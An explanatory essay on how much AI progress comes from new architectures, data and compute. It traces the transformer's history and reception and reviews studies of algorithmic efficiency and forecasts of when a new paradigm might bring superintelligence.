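Some methods give most of their benefit only in large training runs. Earlier research had estimated that algorithms made AI training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested important innovations from that period in small experiments and could account for less than a tenfold gain. More recently, DeepSeek-V3's final training run took about a tenth as many chip-hours as that of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, but Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* notes that DeepSeek-V3's most important innovations work best at scale. A new learning method might likewise be easy to try on a few chips but give impressive results only on thousands.

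Byrnes reads the same history differently. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026), he estimates that, apart from the transformer itself and the choice of suitable settings for it, better learning algorithms have made training less than ten times as efficient since 2018. He takes this as a sign that researchers quickly get close to the best that any one approach can do, which would fit a sudden advance, though he admits the evidence isn't very strong. Even if their algorithms were good from the start, language models also needed years of growth in compute and data to become as capable as they are. Byrnes believes a brain-like AI wouldn't need that growth, but this is the point in dispute.

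A promising method might also look like a failure in a short test. In *Human-like Neural Nets By Catapulting*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern suggests that brains train differently from language models. He proposes training extremely large networks with unusually big adjustments at each step. This might let them learn general rules from little data, but they would perform poorly until near the end of training. Developers who judged the method by its early results would abandon it. They would need enough compute to finish the run, and a reason to keep paying for it, to discover that it worked.

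### Scaling and a new paradigm as separate routes

The Google DeepMind report treats scaling and a change of paradigm as different routes to superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues set a high standard for the destination, a system more capable than large organisations of people, and ask how AI might get there from human-level AGI. They describe four routes:

| Route | What would happen | Main uncertainty |
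|---|---|---|
| Scaling | Developers use more compute, more data and larger models | How much ability the extra scale brings |
| New paradigm | Researchers find a very different architecture or way of training | What the new method will be, and what will limit it |
| Groups of agents | Many AGIs work together, as people do in a company | How the abilities of a group emerge |
| Recursive improvement | AI speeds up the research that improves it | Whether progress explodes or soon fades |

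Forecasters can extrapolate from the record of scaling, but they have no such record for new paradigms. Genewein and colleagues consider a true paradigm change nearly impossible to predict, but warn against ignoring the possibility for that reason. A new paradigm could reduce the need for data or energy, and if better algorithms drove progress, companies could increase their spending more slowly.

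The report also distinguishes new paradigms from extensions of the present one, such as the better memory and continual learning that many researchers are already trying to add to current models. It describes fairly broad agreement that current methods aren't enough for human-level AGI, and predicts that some extensions will be necessary. This is a much weaker claim than Byrnes's. If adding a few components to a language model is enough to reach human-level AGI, his main premise will be wrong, even though the methods of 2025 were incomplete.

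The routes can also reinforce one another. Genewein and colleagues find it hard to deny that millions or billions of human-level AIs, each running much faster than a person, would amount to superintelligence. Byrnes expects the world's existing chips to be enough for hundreds of millions of brain-like AIs. If he is right, discovering the method would lead almost immediately to superintelligence by scaling up the number of AIs, without new chips. If each AI instead needed a large cluster, the supply of chips would limit how many could run at once.

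### Dates before and after 2030

Neither Byrnes nor Sutskever predicts superintelligence by 2030. In June 2025 Byrnes said the new paradigm would probably take 5 to 25 years, which means mid-2030 to mid-2050. He was sceptical of anything under five years but didn't rule it out. In November 2025 Sutskever estimated 5 to 20 years for an AI that learns as well as a person and then becomes superhuman, which means late 2030 to late 2045.

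Someone who doubts that language models will lead to AGI could reasonably choose a much later date. A commenter on *Foom and doom 1* saw no reason to expect a much better paradigm within 5 or 10 years, since neuroscientists have long studied the brain without finding its core algorithm. Another replied that researchers can now afford many experiments that each use as much compute as a human brain does in a lifetime. One such run cost about $200,000 in 2025 and should cost around $30,000 within five years. The second commenter still thought that affordable experiments and growing investment did not, on their own, justify more than about a 25% chance of AGI within ten years. Spread evenly over that period, that is about a 12% chance by the end of 2029.

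An earlier date is possible because this route doesn't depend on new chip factories or power plants. If someone found the method in 2027 and Byrnes's two-year estimate is right, superintelligence would arrive by 2029 even if compute stopped growing. Byrnes notes that language models went from not existing in 2018 to GPT-4 in 2023, even though their developers had to build huge data centres along the way.

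The date therefore depends mainly on how soon someone makes the discovery, and automated researchers could make it much sooner than people would. Patel expects them to, while Byrnes thinks language models will never be good enough to do so. If people have to find it, a slowdown in scaling might make them look harder. Genewein and colleagues expect new paradigms to emerge when the current one reaches its limits, so the search could be most intense in the 2030s.

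## How well researchers predicted which architectures would win

A better way of learning would bring superintelligence closer only after developers had recognised it and trained large models with it. The transformer is the best test of how well they do this. Eight Google researchers published it in 2017, and every major language model, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, still used it in June 2026, according to Financial Express' *Altman says he waited 10 years to work with Noam Shazeer*. If experts could tell that the transformer was better than its rivals, or if a cheap experiment would have shown this, progress in architecture depends much less on compute. Otherwise, companies will have to find the next such design by testing many candidates in large, expensive runs.

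### How an LSTM and a transformer read a sentence

Suppose a language model has to predict the next word after "I grew up in France, so I speak fluent". The word "fluent" suggests that a language comes next, but only "France" indicates which one. A similar example appears in Chris Olah's *Understanding LSTM Networks* (2015), an introduction by a researcher then at Google. An LSTM reads one word at a time and keeps a running memory, a list of numbers called the cell state. Three gates control it. The forget gate sets how much of each old number to keep, the input gate sets how much new information to add, and the output gate sets which parts of the memory to use right now. The update at each word is

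C_t = f_t × C_{t−1} + i_t × N_t

C_t is the memory after word t, N_t is the new information, and f_t and i_t are the settings of the forget and input gates, which lie between 0 and 1. To predict "French", the LSTM has to store something about France and keep the forget gate close to 1 for the numbers that store it until it reaches "fluent". Even if the gate stays at 0.99, only 37% of the stored value remains after 100 words, and almost nothing after 1,000.

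The formula also shows why LSTMs are slow to train. An LSTM's memory after each word depends on its memory after the previous word. Path to Staff's *Everything a Senior Engineer Needs to Know About What's Inside an LLM* explains that a text of N words therefore takes N steps in sequence, however much hardware is available.

A transformer has no running memory. It compares words with one another directly, through a mechanism called attention. For each word, the network calculates three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. The query represents what information would be useful at that word, the key represents what kind of information the word can supply, and the value is the information itself. The network multiplies a word's query by the key of every word it can draw on, which gives each of them a score, and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

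w_ij = exp(q_i · k_j / √d) / Σ_m exp(q_i · k_m / √d)

Here w_ij is the weight that word i gives to word j, and d is the length of the query and key lists. Dividing by √d keeps the scores in a range where training works well. The result for word i is the average of all the values, weighted by w_ij. If "fluent" has a score of 3 with "France" and 0 with itself and the other seven words, "France" gets about 72% of the weight. The score would be the same if "France" came hundreds of words earlier, but the weight would then be split among more words.

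A transformer makes many such comparisons in parallel, passes each result through a small ordinary network, and repeats the process over multiple layers. Within a layer, the computer can calculate each word's result without waiting for the others. During training it already has the whole text, so it can process every word at once and train the model on a thousand predictions in a single pass. This advantage largely disappears when a trained model generates text, because each new word depends on the ones before it.

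Attention requires a lot of arithmetic because it compares every word with every other. Doubling the length of the text roughly quadruples the work, as Verdict's *Could Sparse Attention become the future of generative AI?* notes. The transformer does more calculation but less waiting, which suits graphics chips because they perform huge numbers of operations in parallel. A blog essay, *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand*, argues that the transformer won for this reason and not because attention was theoretically more elegant. On this account, good design and abundant compute together explain its success, because the design was good at using compute.

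### Attention before 2017

Attention predated the transformer by about three years. In 2014 Dzmitry Bahdanau and colleagues added it to a recurrent translation system so the system could use every word of the original sentence instead of one fixed summary.

In August 2015 Olah reported a common opinion among researchers about what would come after LSTMs: "There is a next step and it's attention!" He agreed that more exciting results were probably on the way. But he also called Grid LSTMs, a recurrent design that few people now remember, "extremely promising", and he expected the coming years to be exciting for recurrent networks.

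A year later, *Attention and Augmented Recurrent Neural Networks* (Olah and Carter, 2016) described four promising ways to extend recurrent networks, all of which relied on attention. The networks might read and write to an external memory, focus on parts of their input, spend more computation on some steps than on others, or call functions as a program does. Olah and Carter guessed that these extended recurrent networks would play an important role in the coming years. They were right about attention, but the transformer used it without recurrence. Some of their other ideas also turned out well, since today's reasoning models spend more computation on harder problems and agents call outside tools, though neither needs a recurrent network.

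Olah describes a 2015 study in which Rafal Jozefowicz and colleagues searched for better designs by testing more than ten thousand recurrent architectures. Some beat the LSTM on certain tasks, but none replaced it. Another study found that the popular variants of the LSTM all performed about equally well. Neither study could have found the transformer, because both tested only recurrent designs. Automated researchers could test far more than ten thousand designs, but that would help only if the range they searched included a better one.

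### The reception in 2017

*Attention is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) presented the transformer as a better way to translate. The transformer scored 28.4 on English-to-German translation using BLEU, a measure of how closely a machine's translations match human ones. The abstract on the conference's website gives an earlier result of 27.5 for a model with 165 million parameters, which beat the best previous combination of several models by more than one point. On English-to-French, the gain was 0.7 points over the best previous single model. These were solid improvements on a standard test, and the transformer also took much less time to train.

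Three anonymous reviewers assessed "Attention Is All You Need" for NIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The most enthusiastic called it "already the talk of the community" and predicted a significant effect on language processing "almost instantly" (NIPS, 2017). This reviewer had spent a long time rebuilding the system and reported that many others were trying to do the same. The reviewer found none of the techniques strikingly new in itself, but considered it a major achievement to combine them and make them work as well as an LSTM. The second reviewer thought the architecture was entirely novel and wanted evidence that it handled long sentences better. The third liked the paper and hoped for a longer version. None of them suggested that much larger transformers might have qualitatively different abilities, or that the design would also be used for images.

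The official programme from NIPS (2017) lists the transformer paper as a spotlight, or short presentation, on 6 December, though people sometimes recall that it was only a poster. According to Paper Copilot's *NIPS 2017 Venue Overview*, the conference received 3,240 submissions and accepted 41 as full talks, 112 as spotlights and 538 as posters. The transformer paper was in the top 5% of submissions, but not in the top 1% or so that became full talks. The two full talks in its session were about a platform for training AI on strategy games and about agents that plan using a learned model of their surroundings.

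End-of-year reviews treated the transformer as one good result among many. WildML's *AI and Deep Learning in 2017* (2017) named AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, as probably the biggest success, and said that 2017, if summed up in one sentence, would be the year of software frameworks. It gave the transformer one sentence, in a passage on a wider move away from slow recurrent networks, and listed it among six notable research projects. That sentence did mention the two features that proved important, that the transformer had no recurrence and that it took much less compute to train.

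Geoffrey Hinton was the only one of nine experts to mention the transformer in Axios' *The biggest AI stories of 2017*. He thought the year had brought nothing as spectacular as neural machine translation in 2014 or AlphaGo in 2016. The three advances he found most impressive, in no stated order, were neural networks that design other networks, translation that used attention without recurrence (the transformer), and AlphaZero's chess. Two respondents chose Libratus, a program that beat professional poker players, and several others chose ethical questions. Axios had asked the experts for the most important story, not for the architecture with the best future.

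Some observers rated the transformer more highly. Gwern has said that he included the transformer paper in his June 2017 newsletter and in his list of the year's best work. He left out capsule networks, a rival design from Hinton and his students, which another researcher remembers as causing much more excitement. No ranking of the transformer against its rivals is known from 2017, but indirect evidence suggests that language specialists immediately saw it as an important advance, while people with a broader view of AI placed it well below the year's victories in games.

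Researchers had good reason for caution. WildML describes a 2017 study in which simple LSTMs, when properly tuned, beat several newer architectures. A gain of a point or two on one test could easily have come from better tuning rather than a better architecture. The transformer also needed careful tuning. The reviewer who rebuilt it found that the basic training method, which worked well for LSTMs, seemed to fail, and that the schedule for changing the size of each adjustment to the model during training mattered a great deal.

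### The comparison of 2020

In January 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI showed how large the transformers' advantage was by training LSTMs and transformers of many sizes to predict text. Small LSTMs were not far behind small transformers. As the models grew, the transformers kept improving while the LSTMs gained less and less, and by about 100 million parameters the LSTMs were well behind. Both did about equally well on words near the start of a passage, but only the transformers kept benefiting from the extra context further on, which fits the difference in how they store information.

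This result did not require a very large computer. The 2017 translation model already had 165 million parameters, so researchers could have run a similar comparison then. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so a model with 100 million parameters trained on 100 billion tokens needs about 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which would cost around $40 at 2025 prices. An LSTM would cost more because it leaves much of each chip idle, but an AI company could easily afford even a hundred times as much.

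The delay of two and a half years therefore had more to do with which experiments researchers thought were worth running than with a shortage of chips. In 2017 they usually asked which system translated best, and few asked how much each design would improve at a thousand times the size. Developers now routinely fit scaling laws, so they would probably notice a similar difference much sooner.

### The dispute of 2021

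Late in 2021, the transformer became a test case in an argument about whether AI progress is smooth or comes in jumps. Paul Christiano expected fairly smooth progress. He said he would be surprised if a single innovation turned an algorithm that did not scale into one that did. He didn't count the change from LSTMs to transformers as an example, because he thought the effect was too small.

Gwern objected that this was exactly such a change. Hardly anyone had trained an LSTM with more than 100 million parameters, and he thought this was because larger ones were not worth the money. He argued that without the transformer, OpenAI would have spent $10 million on a recurrent version of GPT-3 and got poor results. Researchers would then have decided that language models needed new ideas or far more compute, and progress would have levelled off.

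Christiano thought transformers were a big deal but considered plain LSTMs a bad guess about what researchers would have used without them. Attention was already popular in combination with LSTMs when the transformer appeared. A world without transformers therefore requires assuming either that researchers also missed attention or that they used it for years without trying it on its own. The second seems unlikely given how many people were working with attention, and how well plain LSTMs scaled can't settle the question.

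Gwern also cited a speech recognition study that fitted scaling laws to both designs. The reducible error fell in proportion to C^−0.167 for LSTMs and C^−0.197 for transformers, where C is compute. To match a transformer, an LSTM therefore needs compute proportional to the transformer's compute raised to the power 0.197 / 0.167, or about 1.18, so its disadvantage grows with scale. Transformers were about twice as efficient in the study's range. Gwern extended the curves by a factor of 36,400, to the compute used for GPT-3, and got an advantage of about 6.4 times. He considered this a minimum because the speech models were already close to the lowest possible error, which left little room for them to differ.

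Another participant checked a claim that transformers had brought a 10- to 100-fold gain in efficiency. The original transformer paper lists training compute and translation scores for the transformer and several older systems. Depending on the method of comparison, the gain ranged from nothing to more than 300-fold, and the French and German results differed widely. Every method had obvious problems, such as how to treat ensembles, which average the output of several models and were popular before the transformer. If combining older models worked better than enlarging them, comparing single models would be unfair to the older designs. Data from 2017 therefore can't show whether the transformer broke the trend.

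Christiano argued that a new architecture would cause a sudden leap in ability if researchers had been using a design that stopped improving at 10²⁵ FLOP when they already had 10³⁰ FLOP available. They could then switch designs and use all the extra compute at once. But LSTMs reached their limit at about the scale researchers were already using, so the field moved to transformers and scaled up from there. Gwern replied that unused compute would have accumulated if nobody had invented the transformer for another decade.

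Others in the discussion disagreed about whether history was any guide. Carl Shulman, who studies the long-term effects of AI, argued that when thousands of people contribute ideas, no single one usually dominates, and that a method very rarely leaps ahead without a cruder version coming first. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned of sudden advances in AI, replied that the Wright brothers' machine flew when earlier ones had not, and that nobody could have predicted the date from trends in travel. The transformer fits Shulman's description better, because a cruder version, recurrent networks with attention, already worked well.

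### When a small test gives the wrong order

In the speech results, the transformer was already ahead at small scale, and its lead grew with scale. A new design might instead start behind and overtake the old one at a larger scale, so researchers relying on a small test would pick the wrong design.

Suppose that in a small test run, a new design has 10% more removable error than the old one. The old design's error falls in proportion to C^−0.05 and the new design's in proportion to C^−0.06, where C is compute as a multiple of the test run's. The new design catches up when C^0.01 reaches 1.1, at about 14,000 times the test's compute. If its error falls in proportion to C^−0.07 instead, it catches up at only 117 times. A difference of 0.01 in the exponent changes the compute needed by a factor of more than a hundred, and researchers can't easily measure exponents that precisely with a few small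 runs.

Real designs seldom follow such neat curves over the whole range. The LSTMs in the 2020 comparison began to level off rather than keep improving along a shallower line, so a line fitted only to the smallest models would have overestimated how well the larger ones performed.

Automated research makes small tests very easy to run. *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* reports that Tobi Lütke, the head of the software company Shopify, ran 37 automated experiments overnight and produced a model of 0.8 billion parameters that outperformed one twice as large. If such improvements held at every size, companies could find better designs with very little compute, but some improvements may disappear or reverse in models a thousand times larger.

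However, a company can avoid testing every candidate at full size by training each design at several small sizes, dropping those whose curves are clearly worse, and spending more on the few that remain. This works well for a difference like the one between LSTMs and transformers, but it would miss a design like the very large networks Gwern proposes, which would perform poorly until late in training.

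### Forecasts since 2020

After 2020, the forecasts on record mostly concerned whether the transformer would spread and how long it would last. The annual State of AI Report predicted in 2020 that attention-based networks would move from language into computer vision and achieve the best results there. Vision transformers soon topped ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition. None of the 2017 reviewers had mentioned the design's potential beyond its original use. The report has graded 59 of its own predictions since 2018, on subjects ranging from research to company takeovers, and 53% were right.

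In July 2020, the forecasting site Metaculus opened the question *Will transformer derived architectures still be state of the art* (2020), which asked whether designs derived from the transformer would still be the best for language modelling in December 2025. Shortly before the question closed, 66 forecasters put the chance at 94%. They were right, but the prediction was easy by then, and the figure doesn't show what people expected five years earlier. On a related question, forecasters give a 98% chance that transformers will lead on most language benchmarks at the start of 2027.

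The wording also matters a lot, because a design "derived from" the transformer can change a great deal and still count. According to *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand*, more than 60% of the frontier models released in 2025 used a mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only a few of many specialised subnetworks. This changes how much of the model runs at each step but keeps attention. Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors, also pioneered mixture of experts.

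Other designs replace some of the attention. A state-space model carries a summary of fixed size from one token to the next, as an LSTM does, but its update is simple enough for chips to calculate many steps in parallel during training. Long texts therefore take much less computation than with full attention, but the summary may lose details that attention could have looked up. The hybrids Jamba and Qwen3-Next combine the two methods and, according to the essay, process about three times as much text in the same time.

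Hybrid models combine attention with a running summary like the one LSTMs kept. Their use of recurrence suggests that LSTMs lost partly because they could not use parallel hardware, rather than because recurrence was a bad idea in itself. Hybrids also suggest that some attention is still valuable for recovering exact details. They make predictions harder to score, since someone who bet on recurrent networks in 2016 could point to part of a 2026 model and claim to have been partly right.

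A third group of designs keeps attention but uses less of it. In DeepSeek's sparse attention, a small component scores the earlier tokens, and the model applies attention only to those that score highest. According to Verdict, DeepSeek reported little loss of quality and was able to roughly halve its prices. Similar designs have spread among Chinese open-weight models. DeepSeek's scoring step still has to consider the whole text, so its computation also grows with the square of the text's length, though from a much lower starting point.

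Subquadratic, a small company in Miami, says it has removed this last step and can handle texts up to twelve million tokens long. One engineer said its model was either "the biggest breakthrough since the transformer" or "the Theranos of AI", after the blood-testing company that collapsed in a fraud scandal. In a test by the data firm Appen, the model's retrieval was nearly perfect at twelve million tokens, and its coding scores were close to the best. The company has admitted that it did not train the model from scratch, and experts still disagree about whether it is a major advance or a clever adjustment to someone else's model.

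So far, changes to attention have mostly made models cheaper or let them process longer texts, and no rival has replaced it. Quanta Magazine's *Is 'Attention' the Essence of Intelligence?* (2026) observes that attention still underlies the current wave of AI. It may have dominated for nine years because researchers found something close to the best design early. Another possible reason is that engineers have adapted their chips, software and skills to the transformer, so a new architecture has to beat the original design plus years of improvements.

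### Expert judgement, design and scale

Experts identified attention two years early, and reviewers expected the transformer to have an immediate effect on their field, but they were much worse at judging how large the effect would be and how far it would spread. Someone who believes that compute matters most could conclude that experts can't pick winners, so developers should scale up whatever works. This record only partly supports that conclusion. Scaling up whatever worked in 2017 would also have been a poor plan, because the standard design was the LSTM, and developers who kept enlarging it would have wasted most of the extra compute.

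The opposite conclusion is that one overlooked design made an enormous difference, and that there may be others like it. Patel's claim that people could have invented the transformer two years earlier comes from Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher. Douglas argues for it in a blog post that he has long left half-finished, so nobody else can check the details yet. The dates fit, because by mid-2015, two years before the transformer, attention was already known and Olah was reporting the excitement about it.

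The claim is easier to make in hindsight. Researchers in 2015 had all the main ingredients of the transformer, but they also had a dozen other promising ideas, and removing recurrence meant giving up the most successful part of their systems. The reviewer who rebuilt the transformer thought working out the details needed to make it work was a major achievement. An early attempt with the wrong training schedule might have failed and discouraged people from trying again. Automated researchers would have an advantage because they could try hundreds of schedules before giving up on an idea.

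Inventing the transformer two years earlier would probably not have brought GPT-3 forward by two years, because the chips and budgets for a training run of that size did not exist in 2017. GPT-3 would still have come somewhat earlier, since researchers could have started sooner on the smaller models that persuaded companies to spend more. The transformer is therefore evidence that architecture matters, but it is poor evidence that a new design can replace a large increase in compute, because most of its value came from making that increase worthwhile.

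A comparable discovery today could take effect faster because companies already own the chips to use it. Christiano thought such a leap was unlikely because growing fields tend to progress more smoothly, and many more people are looking for a better design now than in 2015.

The compute needed for the search depends on the scale at which the best design starts to outperform the others. If the differences appear at 100 million parameters, as they did with LSTMs, a company could test 50 promising candidates for a few thousand dollars at 2025 prices. If they appear only at 10²⁵ FLOP, the tests would cost about $330 million, less than 1% of Anthropic's yearly computing bill. At 10²⁷ FLOP they would cost about $33 billion, most of Anthropic's yearly computing bill, and better judgement about which candidates to test would be worth more than almost anything else.

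## How much past progress came from architecture, data and compute

The value of a new design often depends on how much compute its users have. Researchers measure that value as a compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times as much compute the old method would need to match the new one. If a new method uses 10²⁴ FLOP to train a model, and the old method would have needed 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to do as well, the gain is 3.

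The gain is the same at every scale if both methods improve at the same rate as compute grows. If the new method improves faster, the gain grows too. Suppose the removable error falls in proportion to C^−0.05 with the old method and C^−0.06 with the new one, where C is compute as a multiple of the amount at which the two do equally well. To match a run of size C with the new method, the old method needs a run of size D, where

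D^−0.05 = C^−0.06, so D = C^1.2 and the gain is D / C = C^0.2

The gain is therefore 10 when C is 10⁵ and 100 when C is 10¹⁰. A developer can get from the first gain to the second by buying more compute, without discovering anything new. Forecasters call an improvement like this a scale-dependent innovation. The second factor of ten requires both the method and the extra compute, so one study can credit it to algorithms and another to compute.

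### Small inventions at small scale

Gundlach and colleagues, most of them at MIT, looked for the inventions behind the 22,000-fold gain in training efficiency that earlier research had estimated for 2012 to 2023. The earlier researchers had compared hundreds of past models, so they could tell roughly how much efficiency had improved but not why.

Gundlach and colleagues began with a modern transformer of only 3.6 million parameters. They replaced one component at a time with an older or simpler one, retuned the model, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same prediction error:

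| Older or simpler choice | Newer choice | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling the network's internal values after each layer | Rescaling them before each layer | 1.87 |
| Stochastic gradient descent, the basic rule for adjusting parameters | AdamW, which adapts the size of each adjustment | 1.67 |
| The 2017 transformer's way of encoding word order | Rotary encoding | 1.44 |
| GeLU, a simple function inside each layer | SwiGLU, a more elaborate one | 1.17 |
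| Older schedules for the size of adjustments | Newer schedules | Under 1.05 |

The combined effect was smaller than these figures suggest. If the separate gains had multiplied, a transformer with four of the old components would have needed 3.55 times as much compute, but it needed only 1.33 times as much. Gundlach and colleagues suspect that an old component does worse in a modern network than in the one it came from.

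At this scale, the modern transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM. For three improvements they did not test, Gundlach and colleagues took figures from other research: about 2 for mixture of experts, 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens, and 3 for better data. Multiplying these four figures gives a gain of about 76, which is almost 300 times too small to explain the earlier estimate.

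### Two changes that grow with scale

They then tested whether some gains grow with compute. They trained transformers of 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of 1.6 to 20.5 million on the same web text, and fitted a scaling law to each design. The removable error scaled as C^−0.067 for the LSTMs and C^−0.093 for the transformers. By the calculation above, each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the transformer's advantage by about 2.4.

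A transformer with the older components had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern transformer's 0.093. So inventions since 2017 shifted the curve a little without making it much steeper.

The other scale-dependent change was in the balance between model size and data. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended spending most extra compute on larger models. Under their rule, a developer with ten times the compute would make the model about 5.4 times as large and use 1.9 times as much text. In 2022 the DeepMind researchers who built the Chinchilla model found that both should grow equally, so the same increase in compute would make each about 3.2 times as large. The two rules give similar results at the sizes Kaplan's team tested, but the older one wastes more compute as training runs get larger.

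Gundlach and colleagues extended these curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the typical compute of notable models in 2023. The shares below use logarithms, so that they add up:

| Change | Gain at 2023 scale | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Rebalancing model size and data | 3.7 | 16% |
| Everything else, including mixture of experts | 2.6 | 12% |
| All together | 3,360 | 100% |

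A developer with only 10¹⁶ FLOP would have seen perhaps a 20-fold gain over the whole period. Chips improve faster, since Moore's law implies a 32-fold gain in ten years.

The 2023 figures depend on a very long extrapolation, as Anson Ho points out in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), a review for Epoch AI. The LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the curves extend about five orders of magnitude past the data. If the true difference between the exponents is 25% smaller or larger than the measured one, the total gain could be as low as 485 or as high as 35,860. The two scale-dependent changes still account for most of the gain in either case.

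Comparing the transformer with a plain LSTM probably exaggerates the transformer's contribution. As Christiano pointed out in 2021, researchers were already combining LSTMs with attention. They have also put much less work into scaling LSTMs, and better tuning might have narrowed the gap. But in OpenAI's 2020 comparison, LSTMs had fallen well behind at about 100 million parameters, five times the size of the largest LSTM here, so a smooth curve may also overstate how well larger LSTMs perform.

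When efficiency gains depend on scale, the apparent rate of progress depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of mixture-of-experts transformers, each trained with more compute than the last but without any new inventions. Their efficiency grows by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but stays at twice that of ordinary transformers.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) uses figures from an earlier version of the study, whose totals were higher. In those figures, training efficiency improved 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025 with the historical growth in compute, but would have improved only 155-fold, almost entirely because of the transformer, if every run had been fixed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Its doubling time would have been about 13 months instead of 7.

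Even the smaller remainder may depend on scale. Forethought cites two other studies of mixture of experts, and in each the gain grows with compute, whereas Gundlach and colleagues treated it as a fixed factor of 2. One study estimated a 7-fold gain at 10²² FLOP and the other a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰ FLOP.

### Better data against better recipes

Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, compared data directly with model design. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one public recipe for building and training a model and one public text dataset. They trained small models with different pairings of recipe and dataset, using between 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁹ FLOP. At one compute level, they tried all 49 pairings.

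The recipes ranged from GPT-2's to OLMo-2's and differed in architecture, how they adjusted the parameters, and many other settings. The earliest dataset, OpenWebText, held about nine billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users linked to and upvoted. The latest, UltraFineWeb, drew on scrapes from across the internet, using a program trained to select the text most likely to improve a model.

Patel and Han compared models by their scores on ten fairly easy tests, most of them multiple choice, because prediction errors aren't comparable when each dataset gives the model different text to predict. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, six years of better data gave a compute-equivalent gain of 12.0, and six years of better recipes gave 3.7. On a log scale, data accounts for about two thirds of the two gains together.

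The recipes and datasets also worked largely independently. The sum of a recipe effect and a dataset effect explained 88% of the variation in scores across the 49 combinations. But the gains didn't fully multiply. Changing both at once improved efficiency by 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times in six years, while multiplying the separate gains of 12.0 and 3.7 gives 44.

This result is compatible with the transformer's importance, because Patel and Han's comparison starts with GPT-2, which was already a transformer. It therefore leaves out the switch to transformers, which accounts for most of Gundlach and colleagues' total. Where the two studies overlap, both show modest gains from improving the transformer itself, by a factor of 3.7 in one and 1.33 in the other before adding mixture of experts.

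The balance might be different in large models. GPT-4's training run used two million times as much compute as Patel and Han's largest run. A small model can store little, so it benefits greatly from carefully selected text, while a large one can learn from a much wider range. Forethought cites a study in which filtering the training data helped less as compute grew and eventually made models worse. Many improvements to recipes are meant to stop huge training runs from failing or running out of memory, so they show almost no benefit in small tests.

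The study may understate the value of data for other reasons too. Most of its datasets are selections from the same web archive, Common Crawl. Patel and Han did not test text that companies had paid experts to write or that other models had generated.

"Better data" in this study also partly means data that resembles the test. The Pile, a mixture of scientific papers, computer code, patents and other sources, did much worse than the older OpenWebText. Patel and Han did not find this surprising, since their tests consist of ordinary English prose. Different data would probably have done better on a programming test.

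### Why yearly estimates differ

Another way to study progress is to compare the models that companies actually released. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of ability. They then assumed that

ability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is how much a model gains from extra compute, and b is the quality of everything else. The estimate of k, 0.168, is an average across three families of Meta's Llama models, chosen because the models within each family differ in size but share a recipe and data. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given ability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, every year.

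The estimate is very uncertain, with a plausible range across all three Llama families from a factor of 1 a year, which means no improvement, to 50. Using Llama 2 alone gives 4, while using the newest family alone gives 20. The newest family gained less from extra compute than the other two, so more of the progress is attributed to b.

By these figures, the ability of leading models rose by about 0.55 units a year, and better software contributed 0.3 of that, or a little over half. The remaining 0.25 corresponds to compute growing about 4.5-fold a year, which fits Epoch AI's measurements. But the estimate for software ranges from 0.1 to 0.5 units, so its share could be anything from a fifth to nine tenths.

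"Software" here includes data. If two thirds of the software gain came from data, as in Patel and Han's small models, then compute produced about 46% of the total progress, data 35%, and architecture and training methods 19%. These numbers only illustrate the rough size of each contribution, since the two-thirds share comes from tiny models and may not hold for the largest ones. Ho and colleagues also had to assume that improvements are equally valuable at every scale, because they had too little data to test this.

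In his review for Epoch AI, Anson Ho estimates software progress at about 10-fold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2-fold and 50-fold. At the 10-fold pace, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. Ho thinks the figure needs explaining because the two models' designs do not look different enough to account for that gain.

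Ho thinks better data and scale-dependent innovations both help explain the difference, though he isn't sure they are enough. The argument for data comes from the researcher Beren Millidge. Companies have replaced raw web text with heavily processed and often artificial text aimed at the tasks they care about, and they spend billions of dollars on data.

Some apparent efficiency gains come from not counting all the compute used. In distillation, developers train a small model on the output of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example that Ho cites, kept 97% of the original model's ability with 3% of the compute. That 3% excludes the compute used to train the original, so the apparent gain of more than 30-fold is overstated. Ho and colleagues removed distilled models from their data for this reason and still found a sixfold gain.

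The rate also depends on which models are compared. A LessWrong post, *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, proposes a far higher rate for companies catching up to a level of ability others have already reached. A commenter objected that some earlier models, such as Grok 3, had used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods, which makes almost any later model look efficient by comparison.

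In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes argues that three estimates of efficiency doubling every six to eight months agree only by coincidence. Two concern training, and the third concerns the cost of running a finished model, which he thinks has fallen mostly because of distillation.

AI companies' internal estimates are probably less affected by scale-dependence. Davidson (2026) guesses in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that a company compares each year's best model with the previous year's methods. In his invented example, a 2026 model uses 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match it, which is about a 3.3-fold gain in efficiency. If the company tested both years' methods at the smaller scale of 2025, the gain would be 2.5-fold.

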